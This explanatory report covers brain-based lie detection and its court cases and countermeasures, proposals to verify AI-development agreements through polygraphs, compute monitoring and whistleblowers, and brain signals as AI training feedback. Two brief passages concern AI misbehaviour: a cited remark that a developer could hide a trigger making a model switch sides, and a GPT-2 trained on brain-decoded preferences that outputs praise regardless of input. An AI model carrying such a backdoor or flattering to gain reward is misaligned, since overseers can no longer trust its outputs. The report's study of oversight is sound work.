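A functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner tracks the oxygen in the brain's blood. When neurons in one area become more active, fresh blood brings them more oxygen than they use, which slightly alters the magnetic signal. The scanner divides the brain into cubes a few millimetres wide, each holding hundreds of thousands of neurons. The images show fairly well where activity changed, but only roughly when, because blood flow takes several seconds to respond.

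Electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp, has the opposite strengths. It picks up voltage changes within milliseconds, but each electrode records the combined activity of a vast number of neurons, and the skull blurs the signal.

To detect lies with a polygraph or a brain scanner, researchers have to find activity that differs between lies and truths. Many fMRI researchers assume that lying takes more effort than telling the truth and so draws more blood to certain brain regions. But *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* points out that the same region is involved in many mental tasks, so activity there doesn't reveal which one the person is doing. An honest bookkeeper may struggle to remember who last opened the cash box, and a thief may tell a rehearsed story with little effort.

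The liar's beliefs about the test matter too. *When Pinocchio's nose does not grow* (2013) scanned volunteers who had committed a mock theft, and told them a lie detector was on during some questions and off during others. In two brain areas, activity rose during lies only when the volunteers thought the detector was on. Part of what the scanner measured was therefore a reaction to the chance of being caught, which is very different for a student in an experiment than for a suspect facing prison.

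### A brain scan goes to court

Early studies of lie detection by brain scan often reported accuracy of 90% or more, according to *Integrating Brain Science and Law*, but their volunteers were willing and fairly relaxed. Two American companies, Cephos and No Lie MRI, began selling the scans.

Lorne Semrau, a psychologist, tried to use a Cephos scan in his defence. His companies provided psychiatric care in nursing homes, and prosecutors accused him of fraudulently billing public health insurance at rates the work didn't justify. He said he had acted in good faith. In *United States v. Lorne Semrau*, Judge Jane Stranch (2012) describes how Steven Laken, the founder of Cephos, tested him for free. In the scanner, Laken showed him questions such as "Did you bill CPT Code 99312 to cheat or defraud Medicare?", each with an instruction to lie or tell the truth. The answers marked "truth" would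 be honest if Semrau was innocent and lies if he was guilty.

Semrau passed the first scan, about billing codes, and failed the second, about a separate set of charges. Laken blamed fatigue and repeated the second scan two weeks later, and Semrau passed.

Laken had reported accuracy of 86% to 97% in laboratory studies, but under cross-examination he conceded that it fell to 71% in a 2009 study of a staged sabotage. He also said the method had "a huge false positive problem". In one study, it correctly identified truthful people only 6% of the time. Laken wrote in his report that this meant Semrau's failed scan had only a 6% chance of being right. A statistician, Peter Imrey, told the court that this inference was wrong. It reverses probabilities in the same way as the prosecutor's fallacy. Suppose a test fails every liar and 94% of truthful people. If someone is equally likely to be lying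 or truthful beforehand, failing raises the chance that they are lying from 50% to about 52%, so the result is nearly worthless but doesn't point towards innocence.

The 6% figure is also hard to reconcile with Semrau's own results. If the scans were independent, a truthful person with a 6% chance of passing each one would pass at least two of three only about 1% of the time.

The trial court excluded the evidence, and in September 2012 an appeals court agreed. Nobody knew the test's error rate outside the laboratory. Laken's volunteers had been 18 to 50 years old, while Semrau was 63, and no study had used a third scan to settle a disagreement between two. Semrau's lawyer had arranged the test without telling the prosecutors, so they would never have learned if he had failed. Laken also admitted that he could judge only whether the answers were truthful overall, so Semrau might have lied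 on the most important questions. The jury, which convicted Semrau on three counts, had to decide what he had intended years earlier, and even a perfect scan would have shown only what he believed while in the scanner.

A month before the appeal ruling, a Maryland judge applied the *Frye* rule and refused to admit a brain scan in Gary Smith's murder trial. *fMRI and Lie Detection*, which describes both cases, adds that a false statement based on a faulty memory may not trigger any brain activity associated with deception. A sincere but mistaken witness might therefore pass a scan.

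### Defeating the scanner with a toe

Giorgio Ganis and colleagues showed in 2011 that people could easily beat a brain scan. Their volunteers tried to hide their date of birth among other dates. When they used no countermeasures, the scanner detected the concealed date with 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 33% when the researchers then taught them to make a tiny movement of a finger or toe whenever certain irrelevant dates appeared.

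The movements gave meaning to otherwise meaningless dates, so the birthday no longer stood out. Polygraph examinees use the same approach when they strengthen their reactions to the wrong questions. This was a recognition test, so the result doesn't prove that the trick would work equally well against every kind of brain scan. But someone who only wants to avoid giving a result can move their head, because the scan requires them to lie still.

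### Separating a lie from a selfish choice

In many brain-scan studies, researchers tell the volunteers when to lie. *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* (2021) notes that these volunteers never have to choose between being honest and gaining by lying. When an experiment does let volunteers choose, those who lie usually want to gain something, and the scanner may detect that desire instead of the lie.

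In *Distinguishing deception from its confounds* (2024), Lee, Niu and colleagues tried to separate deception from selfishness by scanning 33 people as they played two games with the same payoffs. In each round, one option might give the player $10 and a partner $7, while the other reversed the amounts. The partner chose between the options without seeing the amounts. In the first game, the player sent a message saying which option would earn the partner more, and could lie. In the second, the player only said which option they preferred, so they could be selfish without deceiving anyone.

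The researchers trained a program on the first game and tested it on people it had not learned from. Given one averaged image of a person's lies and another of the same person's truths, it could tell which was which 78.8% of the time. When it judged single choices, as a lie detector would have to, its accuracy index was only 0.566, about the same as people achieve without any instrument.

The program did almost as well on the second game, where nobody was lying. It distinguished selfish from generous choices with 69.7% accuracy on the averaged images and an index of 0.554 on single choices. It did no better than chance at telling lies from selfish but honest choices. Without the second game, the researchers could easily have concluded that the program was detecting lies when it was detecting selfishness.

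They then corrected the program. Let *b* be the list of weights it gives to activity in each part of the brain, and *C* the pattern of activity that goes with selfish choices in the second game. The corrected weights are:

*b* − [(*C* · *b*) ÷ (*C* · *C*)] × *C*

The dot means multiplying matching entries in two lists and adding the results. The subtraction removes the part of *b* that lines up with *C*, so the program can no longer use that pattern. The corrected program still distinguished lies from truths with an index of 0.560, and lies from honest selfish choices with an index of only 0.533. Given one lie and one honest selfish choice, it would pick out the lie about 53 times in 100.

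After the correction, activity in an area at the back of the brain that handles vision no longer predicted lies, but activity in part of the frontal lobe still did, which is some evidence that lying produces activity of its own. The remaining signal is far too weak to judge a suspect, and the correction removes only what the second game measured. Researchers would need separate comparisons to rule out fear, effort and unpleasant memories, and they can't rule out a cause they haven't thought of.

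### Brain-wave tests and the police

Police have made more use of scalp electrodes, which are portable and cheaper than a scanner. In the 1980s the American scientist Lawrence Farwell began developing "brain fingerprinting", a recognition test based on the P300 brain wave. It compares a suspect's responses to secret details of a crime with responses to familiar items and meaningless ones. Palmer's *Time to Take Brain-Fingerprinting Seriously* reports that Farwell claims to have had no wrong results, with a statistical confidence of 99.9%. That percentage comes from repeatedly resampling one person's recordings. It indicates how clearly the responses to the secret details match one of the other two sets, not how often the test is right.

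The psychologist Peter Rosenfeld tried to replicate Farwell's work and in some studies got accuracy as low as 54%. Farwell replied that Rosenfeld hadn't followed his procedures. In 2013 critics including Farwell's former co-author Emanuel Donchin objected that any unexpected item can produce a P300. Rosenfeld's own version of the test, published in 2008, identified recognition in more than 90% of cases. Another laboratory largely reproduced his results, and Zheng and colleagues cite several studies in which this version resisted countermeasures. Brain waves may therefore be useful for testing recognition, provided investigators have kept the details secret.

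Farwell's best-known cases depended largely on how people reacted to the results. In 1999 he reported that J. B. Grinder, the main suspect in a 15-year-old Missouri murder, recognised details of the crime. Grinder then pleaded guilty. The next year, Farwell found that Terry Harrington, who was serving a life sentence for a 1977 murder in Iowa, did not recognise details of that crime. When Farwell confronted the main witness with the result, the witness admitted lying at the trial. The Iowa Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the police had violated Harrington's rights. It did not decide whether the test was reliable. The test was useful in both cases, but a machine that did nothing might have had the same effect if people believed in it. Harrington's result was weak evidence of innocence, since a guilty man could also have forgotten the details after almost 23 years.

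Indian police use a different method, Brain Electrical Oscillation Signature profiling (BEOS), which the psychologist Champadi Raman Mukundan developed. The suspect listens, without needing to answer, to statements based on the investigators' theory of the crime, such as "I bought arsenic", mixed with neutral ones such as "The sky is blue" (examples from Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog). The developers say their software can distinguish remembering doing something from having only heard about it. If that were true, the test would protect innocent people who had learned the details from the news or the police.

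The evidence for that claim is thin. Yadav, Dahiya and Mukundan (2013) presented research on it, *Differentiating Perpetrator from Witness Using BEOS Profiling*, at an American forensic science conference. But Mukundan invented the test, and Dahiya worked for the forensic directorate in Gandhinagar, which used it on suspects. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check how it produces its results. Axxonet's *Brain Signature Profiling Using B.E.O.S* (2019) counts 605 people tested in 412 police cases, but that count doesn't show how often the test was right.

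In 2008 an Indian court convicted Aditi Sharma of poisoning her former fiancé and sentenced her and her husband to life in prison. The prosecution relied heavily on BEOS to show that she had "experiential knowledge" of the murder, according to Stanford Law School's *Update on Indian BEOS case* (2009). The Bombay High Court later released both on bail. Carnegie Council reports that the court found the evidence against Sharma insufficient without mentioning the brain test, so the case did not settle whether judges could trust the method.

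A government committee might have helped to settle the question. Lok Sabha's *Committee on Brain Mapping* (2011), a government answer to India's parliament, says that officials set up the committee in May 2007 to review the technology and dissolved it a year later "due to a variety of reasons". Finding Dulcinea quotes a review that found a "sub-optimal scientific basis" for using such tests in court. The number of people examined at three state laboratories fell from 227 in 2008 to 136 in 2009 and 78 in 2010.

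In May 2010 India's Supreme Court ruled that investigators could not give people brain tests, polygraphs or "truth serum" without their consent. It did not ban voluntary tests, and the police kept using them. In 2022 a senior officer in the state of Karnataka asked all investigators to use brain fingerprinting, according to South First's *Karnataka Police is encouraging Brain Fingerprinting tech for crime detection* (2022).

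Suspects sometimes ask for the test themselves. In August 2026, three men accused of leaking a medical entrance exam volunteered for a polygraph and brain mapping to "demonstrate their bona fides" (The Pioneer's *Delhi court seeks CBI response on accused's plea for lie detector test* (2026)). India's Central Bureau of Investigation objected that the accused had no right to dictate how it investigated, and the court rejected their request (Hindustan Times' *NEET paper leak* (2026)). The objection concerned who controls the investigation, so it would apply even to a test that worked.

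### Can a machine read a person's thoughts?

Since 2023, researchers have made rapid progress in decoding language from brain activity. A decoder learns which patterns go with which words or meanings, then uses a language model to assemble likely sentences.

In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin used an fMRI scanner to decode the meaning of stories people heard. Three people each listened to stories in the scanner for 16 hours while a program learned their brain patterns. The program then produced a rough paraphrase of a new story they heard. At 72% to 82% of the points in the story, the output matched the meaning better than chance, though it usually got the exact words wrong. People could disrupt the decoder by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story, and a decoder trained on other people's brains barely worked. In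 2025 Tang and Huth adapted a decoder to a new person with about an hour of scanning. The need for long training may therefore not protect privacy for much longer, but the person still has to lie still and pay attention.

Electrodes inside the brain give much clearer signals. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported that 256 implanted electrodes had enabled a man to communicate after ALS left his speech unintelligible to most people. As he tried to speak, a decoder used the signals to identify his words with about 97% accuracy.

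*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a decoder could follow words that the same man and three other people with paralysis only imagined saying. Three of the four trained it with up to an hour of imagined speech, as well as earlier recordings of attempted speech. With a 50-word vocabulary, its word error rate was 14% to 33%. For the two who also tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, the rate was 26% to 54%.

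The decoder could also pick up some thoughts that nobody had told the participants to put into words. When two of them counted coloured shapes on a screen, it detected a rising series of numbers. But when the researchers asked people to think about, say, a favourite film quote, most of the output was gibberish.

The team tested two ways to keep private thoughts private. It trained one decoder to treat imagined speech as silence, and locked another until the user thought of a keyword. In a trial with one participant, the lock responded correctly 98.75% of the time. These safeguards protect a willing user from accidental disclosure, but they would not protect someone from an interrogator who controlled the software and could turn the lock off. The researchers did not test whether an unwilling person could block the decoder, but such a person could refuse the surgery or the training, or fill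 their mind with other words.

### A decoder is not a lie detector

Kunz and colleagues could calculate an error rate because they knew what each participant was supposed to be saying. They showed people a sentence and counted the words that the decoder got wrong, missed or added. When people thought freely, the researchers had no set sentence to compare with the decoder's output. They chose not to publish those decoded sentences because they couldn't tell how well they represented the participants' thoughts.

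An examiner using a brain decoder as a lie detector wouldn't know the right answer, and the suspect might be trying to spoil the result. A decoder's success with a patient who wants to be understood is therefore little evidence of how well it would work on a suspect who doesn't.

The decoder might also output the examiner's words as if they were the suspect's. Kunz and colleagues found that hearing or silently reading a word produces brain activity much like trying to say it. In one participant, a program identified which of seven words she was hearing 92% of the time, and which she was trying to say 80% of the time. If an examiner asks about a cash box and the decoder produces "cash box", it may only have detected the suspect hearing the question.

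Even with a perfect transcript of a person's thoughts, an examiner would still have to infer what the person believes or intends, which is the hardest part. Suppose that during an interview about the missing $800, a decoder shows the bookkeeper thinking "I took the money". That could be a confession, but an innocent bookkeeper might be imagining what the examiner suspects. A thief could also silently repeat "I didn't take it". Intentions are harder still to infer, because people think about many things they never do. The examiner would need to know how the person regards the words, and researchers have no decoder for that.

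### Rules on neural data

Governments have begun to protect brain recordings before anyone can read much from them. More than 190 countries adopted UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. According to the UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026), it covers neural data and other information that could reveal mental states. That other information could include eye tracking or a polygraph chart. The commission also warns of surveillance, coercion and security uses. The recommendation guides national laws but does not bind governments.

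Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut have passed laws protecting neural data since 2024, and Senator Chuck Schumer introduced a federal bill, the Mind Act, in September 2025 (Health Tech World's *Unesco adopts global standards on neurotech ‘wild west’*). The state laws define neural data differently, in ways that matter for lie detection. California's law covers measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system, so it may include the sweat response that a polygraph records, while Connecticut's covers only the central nervous system.

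These laws mainly regulate companies that collect consumers' data and don't settle whether police may compel a brain scan. In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), the US Supreme Court let police take a suspect's blood without consent because blood is physical evidence. But the Court suggested that a lie detector test might produce something closer to testimony, which the Constitution protects suspects from being forced to give. India's Supreme Court took a similar view in 2010, ruling that forced brain tests violate the right against self-incrimination.

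The 1988 polygraph law probably already forbids most private employers in the United States from using brain-scan lie detection. Its definition of a lie detector includes any similar device used to judge honesty, but its exception for investigating a theft mentions only the polygraph. The bookkeeper's employer could therefore request a polygraph test about the missing $800, but probably not a brain scan.

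## Could lie detection show whether people building AI mean what they say?

No existing test could reliably show whether people building AI mean what they say. Lies about the past are already hard to detect, and a promise to limit AI is about the future. A few writers have still suggested testing AI researchers, or the leaders who would sign an agreement, because other ways of checking such a promise have gaps.

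Companies and governments have good reason to want to check whether AI developers mean what they say. The Center for Humane Technology, an American advocacy group, points out that a laboratory that slows down alone may give up its lead. Nuclear rivals faced a similar problem, but they could count physical objects. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the New START treaty between the United States and Russia relied on remote sensing, data exchanges and on-site inspections.

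Shulman and Armstrong (2011) explain that AI is harder to check than nuclear weapons because nuclear weapons need rare materials and large specialised equipment, while AI research needs only skilled people and computers. They expected verification to require "incredibly intrusive monitoring of scientific personnel and computers". They also warned that a country which secretly built a sufficiently powerful AI might be able to withstand any later sanctions. Because punishment might come too late, rivals have a strong reason to find out about a violation while someone is still planning it.

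### Who has proposed it?

The philosopher Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) listed "reliable lie detection" among the technologies that might help a single authority to govern the world and prevent arms races. Carl Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) compared controlling AI with controlling nuclear weapons. Tomasik's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013) called verification a historical weak point of nuclear arms control. A reader replied online that Shulman's paper had suggested lie detection among other transparency measures, but the reader doubted that governments would tolerate it. Neither the paper's abstract nor the 2011 summary with Armstrong mentions lie detection, so it doesn't seem to have been central to Shulman's argument.

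In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Shulman was more hopeful about checking machines than about checking people. He thought AI advisers could be more transparent than humans, and that rival states might negotiate better if each could verify an adviser's honesty and loyalties. But he said such verification was very difficult at the time, because a developer could hide a trigger that makes a model switch sides.

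Another online post proposed scanning AI researchers' brains while asking them whether they were spies and whether they would respect democratic values if AI gave them great power. It repeated a company's claim of more than 99% accuracy, which the laboratory evidence doesn't support. It also argued that a less accurate scan could still pick out people to investigate. But a researcher could answer the question about power sincerely and be wrong about how they would behave.

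*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) contains the most developed proposal. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He describes 28 measures that could help enforce a ban on some AI research. Eight of them target secret projects, and among those he roughly ranks polygraphs and lie detection seventh in priority, ahead of only sting operations. He suggests funding research into lie detection and using lie detection in conversations with high-risk researchers and with officials who would probably know about a secret project.

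Scher accepts that scientists have not established the polygraph as a reliable screening tool, but argues that "weak or unreliable signals could be useful to prompt further investigation." This is true of a weak signal that investigators can easily follow up, but if the signal had nothing to do with lying, using it would be no better than choosing people to investigate at random.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues say that better lie detection could make interviews more robust, but they do not recommend developing it because governments could abuse it. Bostrom similarly warns that surveillance and other security technologies could let a world authority suppress every internal challenge and last indefinitely. The FBI's questions to staff about its director suggest that an accurate lie detector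 would help a leader find critics as readily as it would help an inspector find a hidden data centre.

Governments are taking more interest in who works at AI companies. Just Security reports that in a June 2026 memorandum, the American president told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to help willing companies protect their most advanced models, including by "assisting with personnel vetting". Officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from those models, but the industry objected. ClearanceJobs, which covers jobs that need a security clearance, expects an intelligence bill to bring continuous vetting and behavioural monitoring to AI security.

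Scher notes that the CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests of all their personnel. If these agencies vet people building AI, they could use the polygraph there too, though vetting doesn't have to include one. The 1988 polygraph law generally bars private AI companies from requiring the test, but it exempts many government contractors, so some AI staff could still be tested.

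### A laboratory with five infiltrators

The two illustrative cases below assume that 80% of liars and 16% of truthful people fail the test, so a fail multiplies the odds that someone is lying by five. Nobody has measured these rates for AI researchers or national leaders.

Suppose an AI company gives a polygraph test to its 5,000 employees, five of whom secretly work for a foreign government. Four of the five infiltrators fail, and so do 799 of the 4,995 loyal employees. About 200 loyal employees fail for each infiltrator caught, the same ratio as in the larger workforce with ten spies, because one in 1,000 employees is again an infiltrator.

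The company would have 803 suspects, or about one employee in six. If each investigation took one investigator a week, a team of ten would need about a year and a half, by which time newer models would probably have replaced the ones the company was trying to protect. The company could suspend all 803 in the meantime, but it would lose the work of nearly 800 loyal people, and the fifth infiltrator would still have full access.

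Dividing the company's network into separate sections and recording who opens which files would limit what any employee could steal, whether or not anyone had identified them as disloyal. Those records could also make a later test more informative. If they showed that someone had copied a model and that only 20 people could have done it, investigators would be asking about a known event, and each of the 20 would have a 5% chance of being the thief before the test. Failing it would raise that chance to about 21%. That would justify a closer look at the employee's records, but not firing the employee.

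### One leader with an agreement to sign

Now suppose two countries agree to stop training more powerful AI models. One government thinks there is a 30% chance that the other country's leader plans to cheat, and that leader takes the test. The odds that the leader plans to cheat start at 3 to 7. Failing the test raises them to 15 to 7, or about a 68% chance, and passing lowers the chance to about 9%.

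The base rate objection is much weaker here, because the government is asking about one person whom it already has reason to doubt. A result that moves its estimate from 30% to 68% or 9% could reasonably affect what it does next. But those figures assume an unprepared leader, a neutral examiner and a government that is open to persuasion:

| Situation | Chance of cheating after a fail | After a pass |
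|---|---|---|
| Test as described | 68% | 9% |
| Coaching lets 60% of cheats pass | 52% | 23% |
| Leader takes up to three private tests and publishes only a pass | No fail published | 17% |
| Rival starts out 90% sure that the leader will cheat | 98% | 68% |

Coaching is a serious worry because a head of state taking the test commands an intelligence service. Half an hour of coaching helped some students beat the polygraph, and a head of state could practise for months with a machine and a professional examiner. If coaching made cheats fail as often as honest leaders, neither a pass nor a fail would change the estimated chance that a leader was honest.

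Who controls the test matters as much. A leader's own government would be unlikely to publish a fail if it ran the test. The 17% in the table was calculated as if the results of the three private tests were independent. If they are, almost half of cheats would get at least one pass to publish. If the examiner were foreign, a government looking for an excuse to leave the agreement could choose a strict cut-off to make a fail more likely. The leader's security staff would also worry about what else the questions might uncover.

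Honest leaders would sometimes fail even with a fair examiner. If both leaders took the test and neither meant to cheat, there would be a 29% chance that at least one failed. With ten such leaders, the chance would be 83%. The test could therefore easily destroy an agreement that everyone intended to keep.

The result would also go out of date. Suppose a leader passes, and each year after that there is a 10% chance that an honest leader decides to cheat or is replaced by someone who does. After two years, the chance of cheating would have risen from 9% to more than a quarter, almost as high as before the test. The rival could repeat the test, but each repeat would give an honest leader another chance to fail, and a dishonest leader would get more practice at passing.

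A leader may also not know about a violation. Generals or company executives could run a secret project without telling the head of government, who could then deny it sincerely. Inspectors would do better to ask the people who run data centres whether they have an undeclared site. That question is about a present fact, which inspectors can check in person.

### Checking chips, records and people

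Recent reports on verification mostly recommend checks of this kind. How well they work depends on the details. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, points out that arms control agreements differ in how much access inspectors get, whether an independent body does the inspecting, and whether inspections happen automatically or only on request.

According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors have to confirm both that a country's declared computing is what the country says it is and that no large amount of computing is going undeclared. Suppose a company reports that its chips spent March training a particular model. Inspectors could rerun samples of the recorded work on secure machines to see whether the results match, and use power meters to estimate how much computing the chips did that month. If the declared training accounts for only 70% of the total, the company has to explain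 the other 30%. This gap does not depend on whether the staff are calm or frightened, and another team can repeat the measurement, whereas a failed lie test gives inspectors nothing comparable to recheck.

These methods are not ready. Baker and colleagues describe security features built into chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. They expect that determined states could get round all of them until researchers make substantial progress.

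Small projects are even harder to find. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind two leading AI models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, each took less computing power to develop than eight high-end chips provide. He knows of no technique that could reliably find every group of chips that small. Testing whether an idea works at full scale takes far more computing, so a secret project may eventually have to use larger, monitored machines. Until then, the people involved may be the best source of evidence.

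The reports therefore also recommend ways of learning from people without judging their physical reactions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes and interviews by international inspectors as highly feasible within a year. It proposes holding the interviews on neutral ground. Inspectors could question ten engineers separately about the same week's work, then compare their answers with one another and with the computer logs. They could use any contradiction to decide which file or building to examine next. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit.

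Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to find secret projects. He suggests rewards like those of the American financial regulator, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would also offer whistleblowers protection and asylum. Baker and colleagues want employees to meet inspectors regularly in person, so that a government can't easily cut off anyone who wants to talk.

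Whistleblowing works best when many people know the secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, according to Baker and colleagues. If each person in a secret project of that size had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody did would be 94%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. A government would also choose people who were unlikely to talk, and would watch them closely. As AI does more of the research, small teams will become easier to assemble, though people will probably still have to build the data centres and give the orders.

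All these methods depend on some people being honest. Someone has to report a violation, and inspectors have to resist bribes and threats. Scher describes a scheme in which at least five employees from different parts of a company would sign a statement that the company is doing no banned research. He concedes that it would not work against a highly competent adversary, who could find five willing liars. Even technical equipment needs trustworthy suppliers and inspectors. But a state that wanted to tamper with chips would need help from engineers, and any of them might talk. Combining the methods therefore makes cheating harder, even though none is safe alone.

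Whistleblowers can lie or be mistaken too. But if one reports a data centre under a warehouse, inspectors can check the electricity bills and search the building, provided they have the right to do so and governments are willing to use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections of any site in a member country, which that country cannot refuse, but no government has ever asked for one.

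### What would make lie detection worth studying?

The best case for further research is that lie detection might help inspectors find AI projects too small for satellites and power meters to detect. Inspectors would have better ways to follow up a failed test than an agency looking for a careful spy. If an official failed on a question about a particular building, inspectors could search it. A false alarm would then take up a day of the inspectors' time and need not end the official's career.

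Inspectors could also learn more from a weak test by giving it to many people who would all know the same secret. Suppose they test 50 engineers about a banned training run. With the earlier error rates, about eight would fail if the run never happened, and about 40 would fail if it did and they all lied about it. The difference is large enough that the group result would be convincing, even though the test is poor at judging any one engineer. But the inspectors would need to know how often honest engineers fail in that setting. If foreign questioners frightened 60% of them into failing, 30 would fail without anyone lying, and if the government had coached everyone, perhaps only ten of 50 liars would fail.

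A concealed information test might suit inspectors better. If intelligence officers had learned a secret project's code name, an examiner could mix it with five invented names and see whether an official reacted to it. But the official might have an innocent reason to recognise the name, and the test would show the official's government that its rival knew the name.

To find out whether any of this works, researchers would need people who choose for themselves whether to cheat, have something to lose, and leave independent evidence of what they did. They could run a computing contest with a large prize and a rule against certain experiments. The entrants would consent to monitoring, and the organisers' logs would show who had broken the rule. If entrants could also schedule experiments for later, a banned experiment in the queue at the time of the test would prove that its owner planned to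 cheat, even if the owner cancelled it the next day.

The organisers would randomly give half of the entrants professional coaching in how to beat the test. They would also compare working sensors with fake ones and with plain interviews, a comparison an agency could also run on its own staff. Examiners would not see the logs, would set their cut-offs in advance and would report every inconclusive result. Researchers with no stake in the technology would run the trial and publish the results whatever they were. They would need to repeat it in several countries and languages, because examiners would be questioning people from other countries.

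The number of entrants needed would depend on how the test would be used. To be 95% confident that its false positive rate was no higher than the 0.08% calculated earlier for finding spies, researchers would have to test about 3,700 honest people without a false alarm. Testing the leader needs less precision, and 200 honest entrants would be enough to measure a false positive rate of 16% to within about five percentage points. But those entrants would risk losing only a prize, so their results might not apply to a president whose country's security depended on the answer.

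## Can signals from human brains and bodies be used to supervise AI?

Brain signals have helped to train simulated robots, but nobody has shown that they can supervise a capable AI system. Developers need people to judge what AI does, which takes time and effort, so a sensor that picked up people's reactions automatically would be useful. Some researchers want to use those reactions as rewards to train AI models. Others want to use brain recordings to make a model's internal workings more like a person's. Developers could also check with such sensors that a human supervisor is paying attention or really means to approve an action.

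### How a noticed mistake becomes a reward

When people notice a mistake, the voltage near the front and top of the scalp changes within a fraction of a second. Researchers call this change an error-related potential and record it with EEG. It appears without any effort from the person, even when they are only watching a machine make the mistake.

To use it, researchers first record people watching a robot that sometimes does the wrong thing. They label each stretch of the recording "error" or "no error" and train a decoder to tell the two apart. For each new stretch, the decoder gives a probability *p* that the person has just noticed a mistake. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, turn this probability into a reward for the robot:

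total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − *p*)

The task reward depends on whether the robot finishes the job and avoids collisions, and α sets how much the brain signal counts. With α at 0.3, the robot loses 0.09 of reward for an action if the decoder is 80% sure that the person saw a mistake, and gains 0.12 if the decoder is only 10% sure. The robot then changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Companies train chatbots in a similar way, but they usually ask people which of two answers is better.

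The brain signal can be valuable because a person's reactions give a robot some feedback on every move. A robot rewarded only for finishing a job may never finish it by luck, and so may never learn.

### Robots trained on old recordings

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained simulated robot arms to carry a can past obstacles. In the last third of training, arms that learned only from success and collisions completed the task 0% of the time, compared with 39% for arms that also learned from human brain signals and 54% for arms with a reward that experts had designed by hand. The decoders that interpreted the brain signals were right about 70% to 90% of the time for most people, and arms learned even from some of the less accurate decoders.

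Nobody watched the arm while it learned. The brain signals came from an older experiment in which 12 people had watched a real robot, so software had to control when to play a recording of someone noticing an error. If the simulator timed the recordings using its own data about the arm, the experiment shows that a robot can learn from a correct signal with noise added, but not that a person watching the arm would have noticed the right mistakes.

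Kim, Shin and Jang used the same recordings for another simulated task and varied the weight of the brain signal:

| Weight of the brain signal (α) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 0.1 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.4 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 14% |

Results varied widely between runs, so small differences in the table mean little. But the heaviest weight seems to have made the arm too cautious, since the arm also had the fewest collisions at that weight. The researchers blame noise in the brain signal. The formula may have contributed too, because it rewards the arm slightly at every step for doing nothing that looks wrong, even if the arm makes no progress.

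In the experiment with the can, by contrast, the largest of the three weights, 0.7, worked best. The right weight depends on the task, and the researchers could find it only because the simulator counted successes. A developer who had only brain signals to tell good actions from bad ones could not tune the weight this way.

### Does a decoder work on a new person?

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines infrared light through the forehead to measure changes in the brain's blood flow. It tolerates movement better than EEG but is much slower. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) tested fNIRS on 25 people aged 19 to 27, who watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. While participants watched, the researchers sometimes made the software play badly, so they knew which stretches of play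 were good and which were bad.

Decoders trained on a group of people distinguished good play from bad in new recordings of the same people with an average F1 score of 67%. This score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of bad play that is caught, and guessing would give 50%. On people the decoders had never seen, scores fell to 44–54%. Retraining the decoders with a fifth of the new person's data raised scores only to 52–57%. A company using such a decoder would have to calibrate it for each supervisor, and it might still do little better than guessing.

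The signal also lags five to seven seconds behind events. If an AI agent acts once a second, it will have taken several more actions before a supervisor's reaction to the first one arrives. Santaniello and colleagues have not yet trained a robot or program with these signals.

### Preferences from readers' brain waves

In *Cognitive Feedback*, Harada and Oseki (2025) used brain waves to align a language model, meaning to train it towards what people want. They took existing EEG recordings of 12 people reading 400 sentences from film reviews, and trained a decoder to pick the more positive sentence in a pair. It was right 82.9% of the time with both the text and the brain waves, and 79.3% with the text alone. Replacing the brain waves with random noise lowered accuracy to 75.4%. The recordings therefore seem to contain some useful information, but most of the decoder's accuracy came from the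 text.

They then used the decoder's choices to train GPT-2, an old language model, to write more positive reviews. This worked about as well as training on people's explicit ratings. Training on the text-only decoder's choices also worked about as well, so recording brain activity added little. After training on the full set of pairs, the model sometimes produced praise regardless of the input. For example, it responded with "Absolutely!" when a sentence began with the question of whether "we really need a 77-minute film".

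The readers judged whether each review was positive, but they did not say which sentences they preferred. Harada and Oseki decided that positive was better. The experiment shows that brain waves can help a program identify the tone of a sentence, but does not establish whether they reveal that a reader thinks an answer is false or harmful. Harada and Oseki say it is unclear whether their method would work on more complex tasks.

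A 2026 study, *VLFEEDBACK-EEG*, came closer to how companies collect feedback. It recorded the brain activity of 21 people as they compared pairs of answers from AI models that handle both images and text. The brain data predicted which answer people preferred better than random noise did. However, adding it to existing reward models, which are programs trained to predict people's preferences, did not improve them.

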